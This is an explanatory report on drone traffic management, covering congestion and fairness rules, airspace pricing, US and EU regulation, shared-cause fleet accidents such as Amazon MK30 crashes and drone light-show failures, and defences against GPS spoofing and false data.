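Congestion management divides airspace into cells, caps the number of drones in each and decides which drones wait when a cell is full. In a 2020 study, Chin and colleagues gave this job to one central program with access to every flight plan. They simulated four delivery companies around Toulouse, using one-kilometre-square cells limited to one drone each. The program first minimised total delay, counting each minute of delay in the air as three on the ground. The team then added a penalty for reversals, in which one drone reaches a cell ahead of another that was due there first.

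At 25 flights an hour from each depot, reversals fell from 0.54 to 0.23 per flight with no increase in delay costs. Cutting them further to 0.03 raised delay costs by 19%. The same penalty made another measure of unfairness 17% worse. That measure is each flight's delay beyond what its single most congested cell would have caused under first come, first served. Shorter notice also raised delay costs, which were higher when the program planned flights in five-minute batches than in 15-minute batches.

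A central program needs everyone's plans, which rivals may not want to share. Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Protocol-Based Congestion Management for Advanced Air Mobility*, replaced it with a protocol in which each drone reveals only its current cell and the next one it wants. The protocol repeats three steps:

1. It finds closed loops, in which every drone is waiting for the one ahead to move, and moves all the drones in a loop together.
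2. It turns to the contested cell with the longest queue behind it.
3. It lets one drone into that cell, makes the others wait, and goes on to the next cell.

The tests compared six ways of choosing the drone in the third step, with 100 runs of each on three traffic patterns of 100 to 124 flights from two companies. Choosing the drone with the longest queue behind it gave the least total delay in every pattern. Choosing the drone that had already waited longest spread the delay most evenly across flights. A third method, dominant resource fairness, gives priority to the company whose largest share of any cell over the last ten time steps is smallest. It gave shorter delays to the company that caused less congestion.

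The crossing pattern shows why the choice of fairness measure is partly political. One company flew 60 drones east to west and the other flew 40 north to south. Under the longest-queue rule, their average delays were almost the same. But if each had flown alone, the larger company would have had 63% more delay than the smaller one, so sharing the airspace added more delay for the smaller company than for the larger one. Airbus built its "Fairness Engine" to measure this added delay, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus UTM Developing Fairness Concept For Drone Airspace Access*.

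When each company first removed the conflicts among its own drones, the number of conflicts fell by 26% to 31%, but total delay unexpectedly rose by 6% to 12%. The companies held drones back without knowing what their rivals would do, and much of that waiting proved unnecessary. Without shared flight plans, a company that first removes its own conflicts delays every operator, including itself. Sharing the plans might prevent this.

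The protocol assumes that drones report honestly and obey it, and the team left the question of incentives to later research. A company could gain by overstating how long its drones have waited, or by sending them in convoys that look like long queues. The protocol also decides only one step of a flight at a time, so a drone takes off without a guaranteed route. *A Fair and Congestion-Aware Flight Authorization Framework for Unmanned Traffic Management* (2025), from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, points out that this step-by-step approach does not fit European law, which requires approval of the whole flight before take-off.

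In a follow-up, *Traffic management protocols for advanced air mobility*, Chin, Qin and colleagues (2023) simulated traffic in 30-second steps on a grid of 169 hexagonal cells. Choosing drones by queue length, accumulated delay or reversals reduced delay by 7% to 35% compared with choosing at random or taking neighbouring cells in turn. More recently, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) report in *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* that autonomous aircraft can learn to share corridors without a central manager. It is less clear whether this would hold between rival companies that train their fleets separately.

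### Tokens

Under the rules described so far, an operator cannot give something up to show that one flight matters more than another. Tokens make this possible without money. In the Madrid proposal, a central service gives operators a limited number, and an operator spends more of them to put a flight in a higher class. Providers wait to decide until they can compare requests, so the first operator to file no longer wins automatically. Authorities can require more tokens for crowded places and times. Depot B could spend its tokens at lunchtime, and A could save its own by moving some deliveries to the afternoon.

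It is difficult to decide how many tokens each company should get. Seuken and colleagues point out that if the number depends on stated needs, companies will overstate them. If it depends on flights flown, companies will make unnecessary flights, and a photographer with one valuable flight a month will get almost nothing. Selling extra tokens would solve this by turning tokens into money.

### Prices and auctions

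A fee that rises with the airspace and time reserved makes operators pay for over-booking. If each hot meal flight is worth more to depot B than a grocery flight is to depot A, a suitable fee leads A to give up or postpone its 20 least valuable flights, while B flies all 50. When there is room for everyone, the fee can fall to zero. The regulator still has to find the right level, and Evans and colleagues note that there is usually no basis for setting it.

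In an auction for airspace, the bids set the price. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a flight is worth $5 to its operator and the next-highest bid is $2, bidding $5 wins the slot for $2. A lower bid could lose the slot but could not reduce the price, so the operator has no reason to misstate the flight's value.

This stops working when drones queue behind one another, because a drone at the back gains if the one in front moves. Chin, Qin and colleagues let a queue bid together and split the price in proportion to each drone's bid. In their example, two drones bid $2 and $6, and their total of $8 beats a rival queue's $7. The first pays $1.75 and the second $5.25. If the first had bid only $1.10, the queue would still have won with $7.10, and the first drone would have paid about $1.08. But if both drones underbid like this, their queue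 loses. When drones bid honestly, the joint auction produced slightly more delay than the longest-queue rule, but less when each drone's delay was weighted by its cost.

Later proposals try to give operators an incentive to be honest in more complicated cases. *Incentive-Compatible Vertiport Reservation in Advanced Air Mobility* (2024) designs such an auction for landing sites. *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility* (Maheshwari, Mendoza and colleagues, 2024) proposes a market for airspace at short notice in which operators keep the value of their flights private.

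The usual objection to paying for airspace is that rich companies would always win. Seuken and colleagues answer that a richer company does not necessarily value a flight more. A parcel company may earn only cents on each delivery, so it has no reason to outbid a photographer. The regulator could also return the revenue to operators. This answer is convincing for companies that bid what a flight is worth to them, but weaker for a large company that wants to drive a smaller one out of a town, since the value of a future monopoly can justify high bids for unprofitable flights.

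Long-term auctions raise that risk further. Evans and colleagues discuss a 2018 proposal to sell blocks of airspace in advance and conclude that fair access would be very hard to ensure if the winner could exclude everyone else.

### Rules in the United States and Europe

Neither the American nor the European system uses prices, tokens or rationing to allocate airspace. The FAA's *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation Operator Consortium Listening Session* (2023), slides for companies planning to fly around Dallas, classifies priority and conflicts between flights of equal priority as business rules based on the ASTM standard. Under that standard, the earlier of two plans with equal priority normally keeps its airspace.

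The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) requires providers to process flight requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. Requests for special operations, a legal category that includes police, medical, rescue and firefighting flights, have priority. A provider must refuse a flight that would overlap an authorised one, subject to the priority rules, and may offer an alternative. The article that sets these rules does not limit how early an operator may file.

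A provider may change or withdraw an accepted plan, for example to protect a crewed aircraft in an emergency. A drone that cannot keep to its authorisation must request a new one, and since the law makes no exception for late flights, that request ranks behind every plan already accepted. A company whose flights often run late therefore loses its place repeatedly.

The regulation protects equal treatment mainly through rules on data. Providers must handle traffic data the same way regardless of who sends or receives it, and must share any information other providers need for safety. Everyone must receive official airspace information of the same quality and at the same speed.

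These duties matter most when an operator is its own service provider. European law allows this, but the company needs a certificate and has the same duties to its rivals as any other provider. In Dallas, Wing runs its own conflict detection, while the delivery company Manna uses ANRA Technologies, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA “authorises UTM-based multi-operator BVLOS flights in Dallas ahead of schedule”*. The providers there have a joint governance agreement.

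A company that provides its own traffic management service has advantages that equal treatment of data does not remove. It receives nearby rivals' detailed flight plans, which can reveal where their customers are. It checks its own flights for conflicts. It can pay for a faster connection to the shared index, which can be enough to win contested airspace.

In 2026 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed a lighter form of U-space. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category* reports that member states could leave out strategic deconfliction where traffic is too thin to need it. FLARM welcomes the change in *EASA proposes U-space Light* and counts only one limited U-space area in the EU, while CANSO counted none. FLARM sells collision-warning equipment, so it would benefit if strategic deconfliction became less important.

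If the proposal passes without a new allocation rule, first come, first served will end in quiet areas, where it delayed operators that filed late by only seconds in the Airbus simulation, but remain in crowded areas, where a late filer could wait more than an hour.

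## One fault repeated across a fleet

A company can settle conflicts among its own drones without competing against a rival, but those drones usually share a design, software, maps and daily procedures. A mistake in any of these can affect every aircraft that relies on it. When several aircraft fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

### Why the chances do not multiply

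Suppose a delivery drone fails on one flight in 1,000. If two drones fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from something the drones share, such as a software bug that affects every drone in the air at the time. Shared causes then make both drones fail once in 10,000 flights, about 100 times as often as if all failures were independent. Reliability engineers call the shared portion of failures, here 10%, the beta factor.

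| Drones flying | Chance that all fail, independent causes | Chance that all fail, one failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 trillion | about 1 in 10,000 |

Sending a third or fifth identical drone as a backup therefore adds almost no protection. The same numbers are relevant to an operator deciding what to do after a crash. A particular drone normally has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Once a drone has failed for an unknown reason, an identical one in the same conditions has about a one in ten chance of failing too.

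A shared cause makes drones fail together without changing the average number of failures. Take 50 drones that fly together, each failing once in 1,000 hours. With independent causes, one drone fails about every 20 hours, nearly always alone. If every failure has the same shared cause, the fleet typically flies for hundreds of hours without trouble and then all 50 fail at once. Both fleets have the same failure rate per flight hour, the measure regulators usually use to state a target level of safety. But a 500-hour trial would record about 25 failures in the fleet with independent causes, while the fleet with the shared cause would have a 61% chance of recording none.

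### Two drones after one update

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones failed in the same way at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that one drone cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. On both drones, readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had led the software to treat the drone as already on the ground.

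Bloomberg, citing documents from the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), attributed the faulty readings to rain and a software update that had made the sensors more sensitive to it. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The trigger is in doubt, but two drones testing the same software upgrade failed in the same way within minutes of each other.

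An earlier Amazon model had "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing. Amazon left them off the MK30, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. A contact switch would probably not have repeated the lidar's error, whereas a second lidar running the same software might well have.

Testing in one place can also miss a shared weakness that appears in another. According to FLYING, Amazon did not discover that dust could interfere with the altitude sensors on its MK30 drone until it flew the drone in the Arizona desert. It stopped commercial flights in January 2025 to address the problem and resumed them in April.

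### One crane, two drones

In Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones had the same out-of-date information about an obstacle. *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* reproduces the NTSB's accounts of both flights, which give these local times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site about 1.25 miles (2 kilometres) from Amazon's delivery centre. |
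| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction. |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane. |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre. |
| 09:49 | It hits the crane. Its data stop at 09:49:03. |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves. |
| 09:58 | It hits the same crane. Amazon loses contact at 09:58:08. |

Amazon's crews made these scans twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The morning crew did its job correctly, because no crane was raised at the time. Both drones then followed a planned route at about 200 feet (61 metres). Each part of the operation worked as intended, but the procedure could leave a new obstacle undetected for about four hours.

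The second drone left 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first one's flight data stopped, although a police sergeant quoted in DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) believed the drones had been flying "back to back". That was enough time to keep the second drone on the ground, but the NTSB's account does not establish when Amazon learned of the first crash, so it is unclear whether anyone could have done so.

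A rule that closes a route whenever a drone on it goes missing would have protected the second flight if Amazon had noticed the loss promptly. Nobody would have needed to identify the crane. Such a rule would sometimes delay deliveries because of a harmless radio fault, but the numerical example suggests the delay is worthwhile. At Tolleson the risk to the next flight was far greater than one in ten, because the crane was still standing on the same route.

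The height of the impact is unclear. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197.3 feet and that the drones struck it at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. FLYING says it is uncertain whether the second drone began descending before the impact. That drone lost about 145 feet in four seconds, and contact with it was lost 160 feet east of the crane while it was heading east. This looks more like a fall after the collision than a descent that caused it.

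Amazon designed the MK30 to make an emergency landing when it meets an unexpected obstacle, but neither drone avoided the crane. NTSB Reports, an independent database of NTSB investigations, lists the case as a factual report with no probable cause.

Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the collisions and planned to resume them the following day. According to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, Amazon's internal review found no system faults, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. More inspections shorten the time a crane can go unnoticed, but they do not stop the next drone from launching after a crash.

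The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into one obstacle suggested "a systemic problem". Its view and Amazon's can both be right. Each drone may have worked as designed while the operation had no reliable way to warn the next flight about a crash.

### The cable strikes

Amazon's MK30s have also hit cables at customers' homes. In Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, one clipped an internet cable while climbing away after a delivery, then landed safely. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB considered the incident too minor to investigate.

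A year later, in November 2026, a drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit, Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*. Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026) adds that the drone had struck a fibre-optic cable after making its delivery, lost a propeller and become tangled in the power lines. This time both agencies are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026).

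Two cable strikes a year apart are much weaker evidence of a shared fault than two crashes in nine minutes. The MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet (4 metres), so at many homes it has to descend and climb back past the height of overhead cables, and any drone that does this will sometimes hit one. A delivery count would help show whether the MK30 hits cables unusually often. FLYING noted in November 2025 that Amazon had not updated its count since passing 100 deliveries in 2023.

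The Waco strike did little damage, but it was a warning because every MK30 that delivers near a cable faces the same hazard. Investigators who choose cases only by the harm done may miss early, harmless examples of a repeated fault.

### Five hundred drones and one set of numbers

Wrong settings affected hundreds of drones at once in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. Sky Elements, a Texas company that stages drone light shows, had set out 500 drones beside Lake Eola, each weighing about a kilogram.

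According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones did not accept the launch data at first. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before the show. They then restarted the whole fleet. Every drone showed green except two, which the crew removed.

The drones did not rise in even layers at take-off as planned. The crew had not sent the file containing the final flight paths, and the programmed centre of the show was not aligned with the launch site. As the drones moved into their first picture, they changed position and height and collided. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

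The NTSB published its final findings in September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local radio station's report on the findings, the show's centre entered in the software was about 5 metres from its intended place. The software therefore assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several paths crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the physical launch site.

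The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees. A rotation moves every drone around the same point, so the distances between drones stay the same and don't reveal the error. But a drone 100 metres from the centre ends up about 12 metres out of position. The NTSB found that the misalignment moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators, which is the shift expected roughly 150 metres from the centre.

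The rotation also moved the geofence, a virtual boundary meant to keep the drones away from the audience, so the geofence had the same error as the flight paths it was supposed to contain. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced the fence's standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value, which applied to the whole fleet and reduced the safety area further.

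The green status lights did not reveal these errors. They evidently showed that a drone was connected and working, not that its instructions suited its location, so hundreds of green lights provided no more evidence about the shared settings than one did.

### When stopping is also dangerous

After the collisions, the Orlando pilot let the show continue. He told investigators that pausing it would take several steps and that he had to consider the drones' flight paths and how to recover those in the air. The remaining drones finished without further incident. This doesn't prove he chose correctly, but an earlier accident in Melbourne supports his concern about recovering a whole fleet at once.

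On 14 July 2023, an Australian operator launched 500 identical drones over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour in wind above their limit of 8 metres per second. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), 45 drones were out of position 15 seconds after the first one launched, and another 78 followed over the next 30 seconds. The swarm still moved automatically towards the show area, where the wind was more than twice the limit. Within half a minute of starting that move, more than half the drones were reporting errors.

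The pilot ordered the drones to hold their positions, but the wind prevented it. The control computer then lost contact with almost 400 drones in 20 seconds, and 427 of the 500 ended up in the harbour. The pilot also tried to bring back the worst affected drones one at a time. A command that is safe for one drone may be unsafe when a whole swarm carries it out. In this case, recalling all the drones would probably have caused more collisions, because they had no sensors for avoiding each other.

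The control software displayed the wind speed the drones were experiencing but gave no alert when it passed the limit. The pilots did not know about the display. A software update had added it, and the operator had no procedure for making sure pilots knew about such changes.

A shared cause can affect some aircraft more than others. FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart* describes a show in which, according to the pilot in charge, several drones lost satellite positioning and began emergency landings. The crew recovered 145 of the 200 drones, and the other 55 came down in a lake.

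### What the show operators changed

Sky Elements told the NTSB that it now allows more time for preparation, gives pilots more training, and requires a chief pilot or second-in-command to check the settings before launch. In a statement quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*, the company said that two licensed pilots would fly each show and independently confirm the preparations. It called the accident "an isolated incident" outside its established procedures. The NTSB's final findings weaken that claim, because the company had no formal process for independently checking critical settings.

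A second check will catch a shared error only if it uses separate information. Two pilots who read the same wrong centre from the same laptop will agree. If one of them measures the launch site and compares the result with the software, they can see the error.

The FAA suspended the waiver that let Sky Elements fly shows near crowds and at night, but the company is now flying shows again. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) allowed it to fly above the usual height limit in Fort Worth, Texas, from 7 to 9 May 2026, and refers to a separate show waiver valid until February 2029. Before each flight, the pilot must make sure that every drone's flight controller, the geofence and the show's management software work as described in that waiver.

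The Melbourne operator now sends up individual drones to measure the wind in the show area before launching the rest. The drones are identical, so if a test drone struggles, the others probably will too, and the operator can cancel the show before risking them. It also requires two pilots approved by the regulator at every show, and they can stop the launch at several set points. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an alert for excessive wind, and the manufacturer said it was considering this.

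### From one fleet to mixed traffic

Every fleet in these accidents belonged to a single operator, so none of the accidents shows how a fault would spread among several companies' drones. The light shows are an especially imperfect model for delivery traffic. The Melbourne drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart, and one pilot controlled them all from one computer.

Mixed traffic has an advantage when a fault is shared across a fleet, because companies often use different aircraft and software. Suppose two companies, A and B, each have 25 drones over the same suburb, and a bad update makes all of A's drones stray from their flight plans. Of the 1,225 possible pairs, 300 contain no straying drones, 300 contain two, and 625 contain one. In those 625 pairs, the healthy drone can still move out of the straying drone's way. If all 50 drones had the same faulty software, every pair would contain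 two straying drones.

The advantage disappears wherever the companies depend on the same thing. They may share weather forecasts, an obstacle map or satellite positioning, or use the same service provider, whose failure can affect all its customers. If a crane were missing from a shared map, it would be missing for every company using the map, however different their aircraft were.

Companies may also find it harder to learn from each other's crashes than from their own. At Tolleson, one company operated both drones and could have stopped the second flight. If the second drone had belonged to a rival, the warning would have had to pass between providers. Under the standard that American providers use, that warning shows where the stray drone might be, but not that an unknown obstacle may be on the route. Once the lost drone's flight has ended, a rival could plan a new flight through the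 same place.

A fleet-wide stop would also affect other operators. If the grocery drone from the earlier example were on schedule and had to hover, it would overstay its 90-second block within 20 to 70 seconds, depending on how far through the block it was. If company A ordered all 25 of its drones to hover after an unexplained crash, all of them would be off-nominal in little more than a minute, while company B's drones were still flying towards them on schedule.

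## False signals and false data

Drones from different companies usually depend on the same satellites, even when their hardware and software differ. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow a route, stay inside a geofence and return home. Jamming blocks a signal, while spoofing sends false signals or data that a receiver accepts as real. A software bug or an out-of-date file can mislead a traffic system just as badly by accident.

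### Five inputs that can be wrong

The table shows what happens to the whole system when one of its main inputs is missing or false.

| Input | If it is missing | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positions | Many flights in one area become off-nominal together | Drones stray while their position reports look normal |
| Identity broadcasts | Police cannot tell a lawful drone from a threatening one | Observers see drones that do not exist, or blame the wrong operator |
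| Traffic reports | Drones get no warning of a nearby aircraft | Drones give way to empty air, or hold course towards a real aircraft |
| Other providers' plans | A new flight can overlap one that its provider has no record of | Empty airspace looks reserved, so real flights wait or stay on the ground |
| The network | Providers cannot file or update plans, and drones that lose their control link start emergency procedures | Companies plan from different pictures of the same sky |

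Satellite positions matter most because other safeguards depend on them. A provider normally learns where a drone is from the drone itself. If that position is wrong, the drone flies to the wrong place while conformance monitoring shows it on course. The geofence at the Orlando light show had the same weakness because it shared the error in the flight paths it was supposed to contain.

A lost signal is easier to notice than a false one, but it can close airspace that is empty. Suppose 20 drones over a suburb lose track of their positions at once. Their providers have to mark everywhere each drone might be, and new flights must plan around all of it. Most of the drones may land within minutes, but every provider will still treat the suburb as full until the operators confirm that their drones are down.

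### Recorded events, experiments and predictions

The best-documented cases involve satellite navigation and crewed aircraft. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a summary from the Government Accountability Office, describes two attacks in 2022. Spoofing around Dallas confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures, and pilots fell back on ground-based navigation and radar guidance. Jamming at Denver made aircraft navigation less accurate and affected safety systems on board. Interference can also be accidental, as in 2012, when a truck driver passing Newark Airport disrupted a GPS transmission that the airport used to track departures.

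EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 57 a day. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. The two figures do not conflict, because one source of interference can affect many flights.

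Governments cause some of the interference. In May 2026 a medical plane crashed into a mountainside in New Mexico, killing all four people on board, while the military was jamming GPS in the area. According to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026), the FAA had warned pilots about the jamming, and three other aircraft reported GPS problems. A controller persuaded the military to stop. The crew then reported the airport in sight and chose to land visually, so controllers let the jamming resume shortly before the crash. The NTSB has not determined the cause, and a retired airline pilot said losing GPS should not by itself bring down an aeroplane.

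The growth of drones is increasing radio interference in Britain. sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026) reports a "dramatic increase" in radio jamming by the military and police, mainly to counter the misuse of drones. Lawful delivery drones also use radio signals, so jamming aimed at one drone can disrupt others nearby.

The crews in Dallas could rely on ground-based navigation and controllers with radar. A delivery drone at 300 feet normally has neither, so delays to airliners are a poor guide to how the same interference would affect a dense fleet of drones over a suburb.

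The evidence on drones comes mostly from tests of individual aircraft. Researchers have shown that interference can cut a commercial drone's control link or force it into an emergency procedure, and that interference with satellite signals makes its position less accurate. These tests did not measure how the traffic around an affected drone would respond.

The case that false plans or false traffic data could spread between UTM providers rests mainly on argument. Sharifi and colleagues point to similar attacks on other cloud-connected transport systems, which makes the risk plausible. They also note that public databases of security weaknesses rarely include attacks on drones, so the shortage of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety.

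### Authenticating providers

The first defence is to make every provider prove its identity. An authorisation server issues each provider an access token, a digital pass that states what its holder may do, and other systems check the token before they answer a request. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) describes a trial in which two such servers worked. Wing hosted one for exchanges between providers, and the FAA ran the other for its own queries.

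The arrangement creates a new dependence on the server's host, which decides who can take part. Wing also flies drones, so the FAA recommends considering a neutral host to avoid a conflict of interest. NASA's IT policies made it hard for the agency to connect to the industry server, and other federal agencies could have the same trouble.

Drones and ground stations can authenticate each other, so that a drone ignores commands from unauthorized senders and a ground station ignores reports from impostors. One proposal derives each drone's identity from physical features of its hardware, so someone who captures the drone cannot copy its credentials. More thorough schemes check identity continuously, but the extra messages use time and battery power that a small drone may not have to spare.

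### Signing messages

An encrypted connection protects data only while it travels between two computers, but a digital signature stays with the message. The sender computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that sender and that nobody has changed it. The sender also cannot plausibly deny having sent it, which helps investigators.

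In the FAA trial, 99% of the messages that needed a signature had one, and fewer than 0.1% of the signed messages failed the check. The providers reported these figures themselves, after fixing most of the early problems. The results are good for a trial, but at that rate in daily service, a provider that refused every unsigned message would turn away about one genuine message in 100, possibly including warnings about stray drones.

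The trial tested only cooperative behaviour. The FAA had considered having one participant send deliberately bad data to see whether the others would accept it, but dropped this from the final plan. The 99% figure shows that providers can sign their messages, but the trial did not measure whether they can reject false ones. The FAA also says that the signing rules, which were written for research, should be reviewed again before operational use.

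Encryption between ground systems appears to add little delay. The FAA ran 100 encrypted queries and 100 unencrypted ones, with replies of 5 to 20 kilobytes, and found no significant difference in response time. The link between a drone and its ground station is less protected and harder to secure. According to Sharifi and colleagues, a message format widely used on this link for small drones has no encryption, and few operators use its optional signatures. Encryption on the drone adds processing delay, drains the battery, and can be difficult to fit into existing systems.

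Even perfect signatures cannot show that a message is true. If the map supplier for the Tolleson deliveries had signed its data, a map without the crane would still have passed every check.

### Checking against an independent source

Software can catch false but authentic data by comparing it with a source that does not share the error. Some drones carry inertial sensors, which estimate movement from acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. If the satellite position jumps 200 metres while the inertial sensors show steady flight, the satellite position is suspect.

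Inertial estimates drift, so they can replace satellite positioning only briefly. If the grocery drone from the earlier example loses its satellite position in the middle of a block 100 metres wide while flying at 20 metres per second, a heading error of 5 degrees would take it out of the block in about 29 seconds. An error of 1 degree would take it out in about 143 seconds, less than half of the five-minute trip. Wind would shorten both times. Better sensors cost more and may weigh more, and Sharifi and colleagues list a reliable combined check for low-cost drones as a subject for future research.

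The comparison also needs a threshold. A wide one lets moderate errors through, while a narrow one raises false alarms, which become more of a burden as traffic grows. If the check raises one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours and every flight lasts five minutes, the current US rate of about 5,000 flights a day would produce one false alarm every two or three days. The million deliveries a day that Uber and Zipline want would produce more than 80 a day, and each could close airspace to other companies.

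When two data sources disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. A third source can, if it is independent. For weather, obstacle and traffic data, Sharifi and colleagues recommend comparing several suppliers, using models on board the drone to resolve disagreements, or defaulting to an authoritative source such as the FAA's data service. Extra subscriptions cost money, and two suppliers that buy from the same original source will repeat its mistakes. Small drones also have limited computing power for checking data in flight. Many systems skip the comparison and treat any supplier reached over an encrypted web connection as trustworthy.

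### Identity broadcasts and lawful drones

Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan require drones to broadcast a Remote ID, which typically gives the drone's identity, position and speed and the location of its control station. Anyone nearby can receive the broadcast, and Sharifi and colleagues consider it poorly secured. In 2022 a data breach at the manufacturer DJI exposed more than 80,000 drone IDs.

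Authentication would make false broadcasts easier to reject, and encryption could hide the pilot's location from everyone except authorised readers. Other proposals blur the broadcast position. Encryption and blurring both leave neighbouring operators and the public with less information, and blurred positions are less useful for keeping drones apart. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that the existing methods do not protect against several threats at once and are not ready for deployment.

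A missing record can mislead as much as a false one. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (2021) contrasts counter-drone systems, which treat any drone as a possible threat, with UTM, which exists to make drone flights lawful. If a traffic database updates late or a query fails, a lawful drone can look hostile.

In the FAA trial, a prototype let authorised users look up a drone's serial number in simulated FAA records. Errors fell from 56% of queries at the first rehearsal to 4% at the final event. If police treated every failed query as proof that a drone was unregistered, they would wrongly suspect roughly one lawful drone in 25 at the final rate. The software can avoid this by showing "no record" and "no answer" as different results.

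The Center for Internet Security's *Preparing Public Safety for a More Connected Airspace* (2026) emphasises combining Remote ID and UTM data with other ways of detecting drones. Radar can support a Remote ID report by detecting an object at the reported position, but it cannot confirm who is flying the drone. Radar and similar equipment are expensive, so many towns will have gaps in coverage.

### Limiting the effect of one false report

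Some false data will pass every check, so a safe system also limits how much any one participant can change. Access tokens can restrict each organisation to its own role. For example, a supplier of weather data does not need permission to file flight plans. The federated design limits the damage further, because each provider stores only its own customers' plans. A provider with corrupted data can still mislead others about its own flights, but the fault does not change other providers' plans.

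Providers can also replace their access keys regularly and time-stamp their data to limit how long an old message or stolen credential is useful. Sharifi and colleagues call for shared services that detect anomalies and revoke a compromised source. But if the shared network stops accepting a provider's data, that provider's drones may still be in the air, and other providers can no longer track them. The network therefore needs some way to keep receiving basic warnings about those flights.

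Another proposal has the ground station give each drone a trust score, which it lowers when the drone's path, energy use or task performance looks abnormal. In simulation this identified drones under several kinds of attack. In service it would also have to recognise harmless causes of abnormal behaviour. A drone in a strong headwind uses more energy and may fall behind its plan, so a simple scoring rule could lower the scores of a whole fleet on a windy afternoon.

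Limits are hardest to apply to warnings. Requiring a second source before a warning about a stray drone takes effect would prevent some false closures, but in the earlier head-on example, the gap would shrink by 400 metres during a ten-second wait for confirmation. It therefore seems better to accept warnings from authenticated providers immediately and make them quick to withdraw.

### Planned behaviour when trust is lost

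Operators can reduce the risk of losing the control link by using radios that spread their signal over many frequencies. These radios are light and already common. Transmitting at higher power also helps but drains the battery, and antenna systems that filter out interference are generally too large for small drones. A second control link over a different route works well for fleets. These measures are hard to compare because researchers test them differently, without a shared benchmark.

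If the link or the data still fails, the drone needs a response that works without them. Sharifi and colleagues recommend time limits on outside data, after which the drone flies more cautiously or returns to base. Depending on its settings, a drone that loses its control link may hover, fly home or land. Hovering uses up the battery, flying home requires reliable position data, and landing requires clear ground below.

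If interference covers a whole suburb, every affected drone may turn back within seconds, on routes that nobody has checked for conflicts. Companies could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on separate emergency routes, heights and landing places, and on how many drones each place can hold. This would leave some airspace and ground empty on ordinary days, and it would work only for drones that still know where they are.

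### Requirements and official gaps

The ASTM standard covers how providers exchange plans, but not the message signatures used in the FAA trial. Sharifi and colleagues find that the current American concept for UTM has no standard way to verify that data from outside suppliers is trustworthy. The Remote ID rules require a broadcast but do not fully protect it against misuse.

In the United States, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration have proposed a rule on BVLOS flights that would add duties. The FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025) lists security, information reporting and record keeping among the rule's requirements, and Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes cybersecurity obligations for the drone industry. As of December 2026, the final version is still under review, so none of these duties is in force.

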